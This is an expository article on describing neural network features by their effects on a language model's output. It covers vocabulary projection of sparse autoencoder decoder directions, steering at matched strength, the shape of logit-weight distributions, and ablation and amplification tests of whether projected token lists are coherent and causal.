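# Describing neural network features by their effects on the output

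## What an output-side description of a feature is

A large language model turns text into predictions by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, very few of which mean anything to a person. Interpretability researchers search the activations for units they can name, called features. A feature is a single neuron, or a direction in the activations, treated as one thing to be explained. One model can have millions of features, too many to name by hand, so researchers use another language model, the explainer, to name them. Usually they show the explainer passages of text on which the feature is active and ask what the passages have in common. This produces an activation-based, or input-side, description. An output-side description instead explains a feature by its effect on the model's output: which words become more likely when the feature is active, or what the model writes when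 someone turns the feature up.

### From activations to the next word

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position the model holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes a result from these vectors and adds it back to them. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers transform each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, and layers affect one another through what they add to it.

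After the last layer the model normalizes the vector $h$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(\text{logits})$$

The logits are raw scores, one per token, and the softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. Each logit is the dot product of the normalized residual stream vector and that token's row of the unembedding matrix. So if a component adds a vector to the stream that points along the row for "war", the score of "war" goes up. VocabProj, the output-side method that needs the least compute, multiplies a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens that score highest and lowest.

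A neuron is one of the intermediate values inside an MLP layer. The layer's first weight matrix determines how strongly the neuron responds to the incoming vector, and its second determines what the neuron adds to the stream. Many neurons don't stand for just one thing, which makes them less convenient as units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

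Their remedy was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step, the encoder, turns $x$ into a vector $a$, which usually has many more entries than $x$ (131,072 in some of the SAEs discussed below). Nearly all of these entries are zero on any given token. The entry $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each $a_i$ by a fixed vector $d_i$ and sums the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, which the feature adds to the model's activations when it is active.

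In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat an SAE feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector governs whether the feature activates, and the decoder vector determines what it contributes. Liu and Deng note that either vector may be interpretable without the other. The SAE is trained only to reproduce activations with few features at a time, so one English phrase need not fit both vectors.

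### Labeling a feature from its activations

The usual way of labeling goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for every neuron in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source version for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

They first run the model over a corpus of 10 million tokens and record where each feature is active and how strongly. For each feature, they then pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens, mark the active tokens and their activation strengths, and give the snippets to the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B), which writes a short label. One feature was active in snippets about returning, circling back and being forced to retreat. The explainer labeled it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with the sense of a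 return or reversal. MaxAct, the standard form of the method, prioritizes the snippets with the highest activations.

The last step is to score the label. A scorer model receives the label and some texts, and predicts where the feature is active. In OpenAI's version, the scorer guessed an activation for every token, and the score was the correlation between the guessed and actual activations. Most labels scored poorly. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, that only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached 0.8. Paulo and colleagues added two cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer decides whether a whole snippet activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens are the right ones. With random labels, the scorer gets about half of these decisions right.

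Scores of this kind can reveal a bad choice of snippets. One feature's label, based on its strongest activations, described buffers, meaning things that separate or shield. A label based on snippets from the whole range of activations also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and fuzzing accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.95. But the scorer only predicts activations, so a label could score perfectly without describing what the model would write if someone amplified the feature.

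### Steering at matched strength

To find that out, researchers change the feature and look at the output. This is steering, and there are two common ways to do it. One adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, so that $x$ becomes $x + c\,d_i$. The other is clamping: run the encoder, replace $a_i$ with a fixed value $m$ whatever the text, and decode. If the researcher also adds back the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct, clamping comes to

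$$x \;\to\; x + (m - a_i)\,d_i$$

which is the same operation except that it first cancels whatever the feature was already contributing. Setting $m$ to zero removes the feature altogether.

Choosing how strongly to steer a model with a feature is difficult, because a strength that suits one feature can be far too weak or too strong for another. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered a model with a feature whose direction projects onto "hair" and its variants, starting from the words "She saw a". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes, as it also did when they steered it weakly with a very different feature. At medium strength, it wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At high strength, it wrote "hair" again and again. Someone labeling the feature from the low-strength text would have found no effect.

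Matched strength deals with this by fixing how far the output moves and letting the size of the push vary. The measure is the KL divergence, which takes tokens as the unsteered model would produce them and averages the logarithm of how much less likely steering has made each one:

$$\text{strength} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\left[\sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p_{\text{steered}}(t)}\right]$$

In natural logarithms, a strength of 0.25 means that such a token has become about 1.3 times less likely on (geometric) average. Paulo and colleagues search for the intervention that brings each feature to within 10% of a target strength. They do this because a strong enough intervention makes any feature look interpretable, since the model then produces the same few tokens whatever the prompt. Without a common strength, a comparison between two labels could easily end up measuring the difference in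 strength instead.

The choice of target is a compromise. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used targets of 0.25 and 0.5. They also tried 1 and got similar results, but returned to the lower values because the text had begun to lose coherence. At a target of 1, a feature related to buying produced long runs of the word "purchase".

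### What turns a feature on, and what it does once on

A label can describe which inputs activate a feature, what the feature does to the output once it is active, or both. Bricken and colleagues wanted both descriptions for every feature, and wanted them to be consistent. Some of their features met that standard, including one for which "Arabic script" describes both the inputs and the effect on the output. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active, and the feature raised the logits of tokens used to write Arabic script. When they clamped the feature to its highest observed value while the model was continuing a list of numbers, the text changed in a way that was consistent with the label.

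The texts that activate a feature sometimes differ in topic from the output it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business, finance and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. A researcher who saw only the activating texts would label the feature "business competition" and have no reason to expect this output. The steered text alone would lead them to label it "war" and probably to look for it in war reporting. Someone who saw both could tell that it promotes the idea of war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war", which is a sensible thing for a next-word predictor to learn.

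Other features have little effect that a label could describe. Arad and colleagues describe one that activates on the word "primary" and whose direction also projects onto spellings of "primary". Moderate steering did not make the model write the word, and strong steering made it write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". They call this an input feature and the "hair" feature an output feature. In the two Gemma 2 models they studied, few features had both a high input score and a high output score.

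### The case for describing effects, and its limits

Paulo and colleagues give two arguments for labeling some features by their effects. The first is that the output pattern may be much simpler to describe than the input pattern. Their example is a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to produce words related to reputation. The feature activates where the next word is likely to concern reputation. To describe what those contexts share, an explainer would have to approximate the computation by which the model predicts such a word, and this should get harder as models become more capable. To describe the effect, the explainer only has to recognize a list of related words. The feature's activation-based label scored 0.6 on detection, not far above chance.

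There is some evidence that this example is not isolated. Across features in that layer, Paulo and colleagues found that those with poor activation-based labels tended to have effects that were easier to explain. The correlation was slight, and there was little correlation in early layers because the explainer could describe the effects of hardly any features there. The argument holds for a class of features found mostly in late layers, and was not meant to cover all features.

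The other argument for output-side descriptions is that their evidence is causal. Anyone steering a model needs to know what the intervention will do, and activation-based labels have been a poor guide to that. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested OpenAI's neuron labels both observationally and by intervention. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates in the observational test and little or no causal effect in the interventional one. Neurons are messier than SAE features, but the problem persists with SAEs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines the common practice of ranking SAE features by how closely their activations track some behavior, and points out that a higher rank need not mean a larger effect when someone intervenes.

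The causal argument supports only labels that come from an intervention, such as those of TokenChange, which amplifies a feature on sample prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. VocabProj involves no intervention, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who proposed it for labeling, class it as correlative. Even with an intervention, an effect found on one set of prompts may not hold on another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering effects varied with the input and were sometimes the opposite of those intended.

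Another objection is that an effect label does not describe when the feature will activate. This hardly matters for steering, because the person steering decides when the feature is on, but it matters a great deal for monitoring. If someone who knew the "war" feature only by that label built an alarm on it, the alarm would go off at news of a takeover battle. Steering can't show when the feature activates either, because it forces the feature on in prompts where it might never have activated by itself, and the resulting behavior may not be something the model ordinarily does. Bricken and colleagues worried about a version of this problem with their logit scores. A feature might be active only where other features have already made its tokens extremely unlikely, so that promoting them changes almost nothing. They ruled this out for the Arabic feature by removing it on real text and checking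 which predictions got worse.

Labels built from lists of tokens are also limited to what the vocabulary can express, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge. If a feature tracks position in the text, for example, the list may show no readable sign of it. The researchers recommend giving the explainer evidence about both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. In their tests, labels based on both generally did best.

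## Projecting a feature's decoder direction onto the vocabulary

VocabProj describes a feature without running any text through the model. It applies the unembedding matrix to the feature's direction as if the residual stream held nothing else. An explainer then writes a label from the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The idea is older than sparse autoencoders, and researchers first applied it to whole activation vectors.

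### From the logit lens to logit weights

The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens, which decodes the residual stream after a middle layer of GPT-2 as if that layer were the last. The top guesses partway through the network were often wrong but sensible. For example, after "GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" in the middle layers and became the correct "oregressive" in later ones. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense.

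This could have failed, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and make exactly the same predictions, leaving the middle layers unreadable. According to the post, it works because each layer adds to its input and can easily leave most of it unchanged, so the network tends to keep one coordinate system throughout. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other families of language model. Even where the lens seemed to work, its output was hard to interpret, because models can represent the same feature differently at different layers.

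The next step was to project the parts of an MLP layer separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer's output as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\,v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

They call the neuron's input weights $k_i$ its key vector and its output weights $v_i$ its value vector. An SAE decoder computes a sum of the same form, so the method also applies to SAE features.

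Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's value vector by the output embedding matrix and took the top token. They compared it with the word that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers of a 16-layer model. From layer 11, the match rate rose quickly to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. One neuron in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and 92% of the 50 passages that activated it most continued with "part", as in "owing in large part". The researchers described their assumption that all layers share one embedding space as naive, and suggested that the lower layers may not share it.

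Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for patterns among the tokens a vector promotes, which is a looser test than checking a single next word. Graduate students read the top 30 tokens for individual value vectors and marked any pattern that covered at least four of them. In GPT-2, 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, against 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. One list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". Patterns appeared in every layer. When a whole layer's output was projected instead, only 11.8% of the tokens fitted a pattern, excluding patterns of stopwords and punctuation. This is a good reason to project features one at a time.

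In the same study, the researchers also tested whether the lists could guide an intervention. They chose ten value vectors with top tokens like "safe" and "thank" and fixed their coefficients at a high value. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Finding the vectors took less than five minutes. The projections were therefore at least a rough guide to the vectors' effects. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later compared vectors of this kind with SAE features and found them nearly as interpretable.

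Bricken and colleagues computed "logit weights" for SAE features and displayed them beside the texts that activated each feature. Their SAE decomposed neuron activations inside the MLP, so they first multiplied each feature direction by the MLP's output weights to get the corresponding vector in the residual stream. Their model had only one layer, so only normalization and unembedding followed the MLP. This makes the projection much more reliable than it is in the middle of a deep network.

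The logit weights of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature formed a large cluster around zero and a small one at much higher values, made up of Arabic characters and fragments of them. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a closely matching feature. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights agreed less well because those in the central cluster did not match. Bricken and colleagues suspect that these central weights are interference. Ideally they would be zero, but the model cannot make them so because so many features share the same dimensions. If this is right, a label should be based only on the tokens at the ends of the ranking.

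### The VocabProj procedure

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this kind of display into an automatic labeling method. For a feature with vector $v_f$, they compute

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

where LayerNorm is the model's final normalization step and $w$ contains one score per token. For an SAE feature, $v_f$ is the decoder direction. For a neuron, it is the value vector. They sort the scores and pass the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens to the explainer, GPT-4o mini. In GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the explainer sees about 0.2% of the ranking.

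In their prompt, Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the tokens as related to one vector and ask for the vector's most likely meaning or function. They warn that the list may contain noise, such as unrelated terms, symbols and programming jargon. They also tell the explainer not to consider or mention that the words may come from several languages. The answer should be one specific sentence about the theme that the most relevant tokens share. For a feature in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B, the explainer's answer was birdwatching and ornithology, including spotting and recording species. The researchers tried other prompts, some with worked examples for each model, and saw no significant improvement.

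The prompt omits the size of the scores and the fact that they concern the next token. It also gives the explainer no way to answer that the tokens share no theme. This matters because the graduate students in the 2022 study found patterns for 16% of the tokens that random vectors produced. A fluent label is therefore weak evidence that the feature had a readable projection.

### A worked example

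This example uses a model with three dimensions and four tokens, and a feature with the vector $v = (2, 0, -1)$. We leave out normalization for now. Each token's score is the dot product of $v$ with that token's row in the unembedding matrix. For "war", the score is $2 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 + (-1) \times (-1) = 3$. The last two columns show how an invented set of next-token probabilities changes when the feature's activation goes from 0 to 1.

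| Token | Row | Score | Probability without the feature | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | (1, 0, −1) | 3 | 10% | 68% |
| trade | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| the | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 60% | 20% |
| peace | (−1, 1, 0) | −2 | 10% | 0.5% |

The softmax exponentiates the logits, so the feature's effect on the odds between any two tokens depends on the gap between their scores. "War" scores 3 more than "the", so the feature multiplies the odds of "war" against "the" by $e^3$, or about 20. This raises them from 1:6 to more than 3:1. The gap between "war" and "peace" is 5, so the feature multiplies those odds by about 148.

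"Trade" has a positive score, but its probability falls by almost half because probabilities must sum to one and "war" now has most of the total. Geva and colleagues (2022) describe a positive score as raising a token's probability, which is convenient shorthand but strictly true only before the softmax divides by the total. A score of zero has no special meaning either, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Bricken and colleagues therefore shift each feature's logit weights so that the median is zero.

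The feature's activation scales every token's score. At an activation of 0.5, the gap between "war" and "the" shrinks to 1.5 and the factor to about 4.5. At an activation of 2, the gap is 6 and the factor is about 403. Geva and colleagues call the score static because it comes from the weights alone, and the activation dynamic because it depends on the input. The order of the tokens is the same at every positive activation, so VocabProj can produce its list without measurements of the feature's activation.

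The list can't show whether the effect is large enough to notice. If "war" starts with a probability of one in a million, multiplying it by 20 raises it only to about 20 in a million. Some neurons also take negative activations, which reverse the order of the list and promote the tokens at the bottom. SAE features with the common ReLU activation function don't have this problem because their activations are never negative.

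### Why normalizing one direction is an approximation

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation (models usually also rescale each entry by a learned amount). The toy vector has a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of about 1.25. After normalization, the words stay in the same order, with scores of 2.4 for "war", 0.13 for "trade", −0.27 for "the" and −1.6 for "peace".

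But the model normalizes the whole residual stream, not this vector alone, so the divisor depends on everything that contributes to the stream. Suppose the stream has a standard deviation of 10 and the feature has an activation of 4. Ignoring the feature's own small influence on the divisor, the feature widens the logit gap between "war" and "the" by about 1.3, which multiplies the odds of "war" relative to "the" by a little under 4. VocabProj gives a gap of 2.7 for the same feature whatever its activation, because $v$ and $4v$ are identical after normalization. Its scores can rank tokens for one feature, but they can't be used to compare the strength of different features' effects.

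The ranking seems fairly robust to omitting normalization. Geva and colleagues projected every value vector in GPT-2 with and without normalization and compared the top 30 tokens. On average, the two lists shared 64.5% of all the tokens that appeared on either one, which corresponds to 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. Lists from random vectors shared almost none. A clear theme would still be recognizable after six or seven tokens changed, but a borderline one might not.

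Bricken and colleagues handled normalization differently, removing the mean and replacing the changing divisor with a fixed scaling, which makes the whole path to the logits linear. They noted that a poor approximation here could also make logit weights overstate a feature's effect, but they saw no sign of this when they tested removing the Arabic feature.

Some neurons affect the output mainly through normalization. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium with an unusually long output vector, but its logit effects varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron in the model. Fixing its activation at higher values sharply increased the divisor in the final normalization. This moved all the logits closer together and made the prediction less certain, but barely changed the ranking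 of tokens, much like raising the temperature. VocabProj would still return 100 tokens for this neuron, and the explainer would still have to look for a theme in them.

### Choosing the vectors and the matrix

An SAE feature's decoder vector and the unembedding matrix together form the feature's direct path to the logits, so pairing them suits an output-side description. Pairing the encoder vector with the embedding matrix instead indicates which input tokens activate the feature. When Liu and Deng applied both pairings to the same features, early-layer features that respond to particular tokens were visible with the encoder and embedding but not with the decoder and unembedding.

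Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the decoder and encoder vectors by the share of features whose labels passed an input-side test. A language model uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if the first five produce a higher average activation. On 64 features from Llama 3.1 8B, with the unembedding matrix, labels from the decoder vector passed 27% of the time and labels from the encoder vector 14%. On 24 features from GPT-2 small, the figures were 29% and 25%. The intervals were wide and overlapped in both models.

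A larger test kept the decoder vector and compared the two matrices (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| Model | Features | Unembedding | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 260 | 0.41 (0.35–0.47) | 0.37 (0.31–0.43) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 320 | 0.14 (0.11–0.19) | 0.12 (0.08–0.16) |
| GPT-2 small | 120 | 0.20 (0.13–0.28) | 0.13 (0.08–0.21) |

The unembedding matrix scored higher in all three models, but the intervals overlap in each. The largest difference, seven points in GPT-2 small, is also the hardest to explain. That model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as Bloom and Lin (2024) note in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, so both variants should have produced nearly the same lists unless the software had processed the two copies differently. A seven-point difference there suggests that the four-point difference for Gemma may not mean much. The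 test also measures how well a label predicts activations, which is the wrong measure for an output-side method. The case for using the decoder and the unembedding matrix rests mainly on how the model works.

Even the right pair can give a misleading list. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined features that activate on a single token and compared each one's decoder vector with the embedding of that token. The average cosine similarity was 0.674, against 0.392 for features with several meanings, and it fell in deeper layers. In a model that uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, VocabProj will tend to list the token that such a feature activates on. This looks like a prediction that the model will repeat the token, but the feature may only be passing information about it to later layers. The "primary" feature that Arad and colleagues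 steered with little success could be an example.

### Sorting features by the shape of their scores

The top and bottom 50 tokens are a small part of the ranking. Bloom and Lin looked at the whole distribution of logit weights, for SAE features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and summarized each one with its standard deviation $s$, skewness and kurtosis. With $V$ tokens and mean score $\mu$,

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{w_t-\mu}{s}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{w_t-\mu}{s}\right)^4$$

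Skewness is positive when the long tail is on the right. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a feature gives 100 tokens in a 10,000-token vocabulary a score of 1 and the rest 0, the skewness is 9.8 and the kurtosis is 98. If the 100 tokens score −1 instead, the skewness becomes −9.8 and the kurtosis stays at 98. A feature that gives half the vocabulary 1 and the other half 0 has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1, the lowest value possible.

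Gurnee and colleagues had found all three shapes among the neurons of GPT-2 medium. One prediction neuron raised the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and one suppression neuron lowered the logits of tokens containing an open parenthesis. A partition neuron raised the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowered those of the rest. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onward, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end.

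Bloom and Lin found similar groups among SAE features. Prediction features have strong positive skew and promote a recognizable class of tokens, such as verbs ending in "-ing" (feature 5382). Partition features have a wide spread and low kurtosis, often with two humps. Feature 4467, for example, promotes tokens that do not begin with a space. Another group, with very high kurtosis and a small spread, promotes only a few tokens, such as those that close a bracket or a quotation.

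Suppression features were less clear-cut. Like suppression neurons, they had negative skew, but their kurtosis was low, while the neurons' was high. Bloom and Lin thought they might be partition features that work in narrower contexts, so the parenthesis neuron remains the cleaner example. Bloom and Lin set no exact thresholds for the classes and did not count the features in each. Most distributions were roughly bell-shaped with a few outliers. Feature 6649 was a typical case, with its highest tokens related to statistics and its lowest showing no obvious theme.

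A short list of a feature's top tokens can hide what the feature does. The top tokens for feature 4467 gave little sign of its function because what they shared was a missing space. Bloom and Lin used a method from genetics that can detect such properties. They choose a set of tokens in advance, then go down the feature's ranking, adding to a running total for each token in the set and subtracting for every other token. A high peak in the total means that the set is concentrated near the top of the ranking.

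Feature 89's top tokens were pairs of capital letters after a space, but the test suggested that it promotes words in capitals generally. The test also exposed errors in the token set for feature 5382. The supposed "-ing" verbs that the feature failed to promote were tokens such as "Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the grammar software had mislabeled as verbs. However, someone has to think of the right set beforehand, whereas an explainer can propose a theme that nobody had listed.

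### Limits of a token list

A list of words can't describe what some features do. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the first few layers of GPT-2 medium whose activation depends on the token's position in the text. They also found a neuron in layer 4 that makes an attention head in the next layer attend to the first token, which effectively switches the head off. A neuron like this affects the output only through later layers, and a direct projection doesn't show this effect unless researchers correct for those layers. Projections are also often unreadable. Only about a quarter of the SAE features that Liu and Deng sampled from two Gemma 2 models passed their test for a readable projection.

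Even when the list has a theme, it may be messy. Tokens are often fragments of words. One value vector that Geva and colleagues used to reduce toxic text had "transparency", "disclosure" and "humility" among its top ten tokens, along with "parency" and "iquette". Their annotators took eight and a half minutes per vector on average. They had no context to clarify ambiguous words, and some patterns, such as a list of villages near European rivers, required outside knowledge to recognize.

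The instruction to ignore differences in language helps when a feature promotes "war" in six languages. It would work badly for a neuron that Bricken and colleagues describe, which activates on a mixture of non-English languages and has Russian and Korean tokens among its highest logit weights. The languages are that neuron's theme, but the explainer has been told to ignore them.

The more serious omission in the 2025 pipeline is the direction of the effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that, for simplicity, they did not distinguish the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses. In the toy example, the explainer would receive "war" and "peace" together and might reasonably produce the label "conflict and its resolution". This label doesn't indicate that turning the feature up makes "peace" almost disappear.

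Adding activation-based evidence does not necessarily help. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. They think a neuron that suppresses years, for example, activates when a year is plausible but not certain, and lowers the model's confidence. The activating texts and the projection would then both suggest the label "years", but someone who amplified the neuron to get more years would get fewer.

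It would be easy to give the explainer two labelled lists, one of the highest-scoring tokens and one of the lowest, though Bloom and Lin found that the negative end is rarely readable. Their feature 2896 is an exception. It promotes "Mr" and men's names, and its ten lowest tokens mostly relate to women. Its scores have no negative skew, so the statistics alone would not have identified it as a feature that suppresses tokens.

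## How many features have a readable projection, and whether interventions confirm it

VocabProj produces a list of tokens for any feature, even one whose direction has no theme. How much we can trust these lists depends on how often they make sense and whether the listed tokens become more likely when the feature is active. Liu and Deng counted the readable lists, then tested some by removing features. Arad and colleagues tested lists by amplifying features.

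### Measuring whether a list is coherent

Liu and Deng wanted to sort features without asking a language model to read every list. They tried 23 measures and kept three that overlapped only moderately.

Levenshtein similarity compares spellings. It counts the single-character edits that turn one token into another and divides by the length of the longer token:

$$\text{similarity}(s,t) = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}(s,t)}{\max(|s|,|t|)}$$

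A feature's score is the average similarity over all pairs of its top 10 tokens. "Trust" and "distrust" (ignoring capitals) are three edits apart and the longer word has eight letters, so their similarity is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. "Red" and "blue" have a similarity of zero.

Cosine similarity uses the same ten tokens but compares their embeddings, so it can be high for words that the model represents as related even if they look nothing alike. Top-100 entropy ignores what the tokens are and measures how far a few of them dominate. It applies a softmax to the 100 highest scores and computes

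$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \ln p_i$$

The quantity $e^H$ is an effective number of tokens. It is 100 if all the scores are equal and close to 1 if one token has nearly all of the total score.

A feature passes if both similarity measures are high enough and its entropy is low enough. One feature that passed, in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, had "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" among its top ten tokens.

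None of the measures has a natural cutoff, because features are spread continuously along each one. After inspecting features at various settings, Liu and Deng therefore chose a layer two-thirds of the way through each model and used its median on each measure as the threshold for every layer. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature counts as readable if it has a Levenshtein similarity of at least about 0.19, a cosine similarity of at least about 0.33 and an entropy below 0.55, or 1.7 effective tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B the entropy limit is 2.9, or about 18 effective tokens, so "readable" does not mean quite the same thing in the two models.

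Because the cutoffs are medians, half the features in the chosen layer pass each test, so at most half can pass all three. If the measures were independent, one in eight would pass all three.

### The share of features that pass

With these thresholds, the average pass rate across layers is 24.0% in Gemma 2 2B, 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. Setting the thresholds at a different percentile of the same layer changes the rates a great deal:

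| Percentile used for the thresholds | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th (loosest) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 50th (the one chosen) | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 75th (strictest) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The figure of "about a quarter" therefore depends on the standard chosen, and a different standard could reasonably give a tenth or a half. Comparisons between layers depend much less on this choice. Across the whole range of thresholds, the ranking of layers by pass rate had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original ranking.

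In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer. The early layers probably differ because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a feature's token list can contain the token that activates it, while Llama uses two separate matrices. Projecting Llama's encoder vectors with its embedding matrix instead gave a pass rate that was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model.

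To check whether the criteria pick out lists that a reader would call coherent, they used Llama 3 70B Instruct as a judge. For each of eight layers per model and projection, the model received the top five tokens of 1,000 features that passed all three criteria and 1,000 that failed all three, without being told which was which. It answered yes or no to whether each feature's tokens expressed one coherent meaning. The mean Cohen's kappa between its answers and the criteria was 0.83. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, which is 50% in an evenly split sample, so 0.83 corresponds to raw agreement of about 91.5%.

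The judge and the formula agree well on the easy cases. The sample left out features that passed one or two of the criteria, where the two would most often differ. Even among the clear failures in Gemma 2 9B, the judge found a coherent meaning in about 14%. Its instructions included a list of color words as an example of coherence, and such a list would score badly on spelling. The criteria favor lists of one word in many forms, so they probably miss some readable lists of related but different words.

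### Removing a feature and watching its top token

A coherent list is only a prediction about what the feature does. To test it, Liu and Deng sampled 100 passing features from each of eight layers in Gemma 2 9B and eight in Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, they took the text on which it was most active, cut the text off where the activation peaked, and set the activation to zero. They then recorded how much this changed the logit of the top token in the feature's list.

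For comparison, they removed a control feature that was active at the same position in the same text. The control had failed all three criteria, and its decoder direction's length was within 5% of the tested feature's. They found a suitable control for 51 to 99 of the features in each layer.

Removing the feature with the readable list moved the logit more than removing its control in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. A change of 0.8 multiplies or divides the token's odds by 2.2, relative to a token whose logit does not change. The factor is about 1,200 for a change of 7.1 and 1.14 for a change of 0.13. The largest effects came from the deepest Gemma layer tested, where little processing remains between the feature and the output.

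This comparison favors the features with readable lists. Liu and Deng scored both removals on the readable feature's top token, which there was no particular reason to expect the control to affect, and they used the text on which the readable feature peaked. They also matched the lengths of the two decoder directions but not the activations that multiply them, so removing the control probably took a smaller vector out of the residual stream. A fairer control would remove a vector of the same size.

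They also compared absolute changes, which shows that the feature affects its top token but not that it promotes it. A logit can also change a lot while the token remains very unlikely. In layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, the median logit change was 1.4, but the median KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the intervention was only 0.04.

The experiment did not test whether removing a feature with an incoherent list changes the logit of that feature's own top token. It might well do so, since such a feature also adds a vector that points towards its top tokens. The list would then describe the feature's direct effect accurately, even though no one could summarize it in a phrase. The experiment also removed each readable feature from only one text, where the feature was strongest, so it does not show the effect of removal under ordinary conditions.

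### Checking a list by amplifying the feature

Arad and colleagues studied the question through steering. They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, took each feature's top 20 projected tokens, and gave the feature two scores.

The input score measures how well the list matches what activates the feature. They take the token with the highest activation from each of 20 to 100 texts on which the feature is strongly active. The score is the fraction of these tokens that appear on the list.

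The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model likely to produce something on the list. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increase the feature's activation by ten times the highest activation of any feature there. They then find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the score is

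$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

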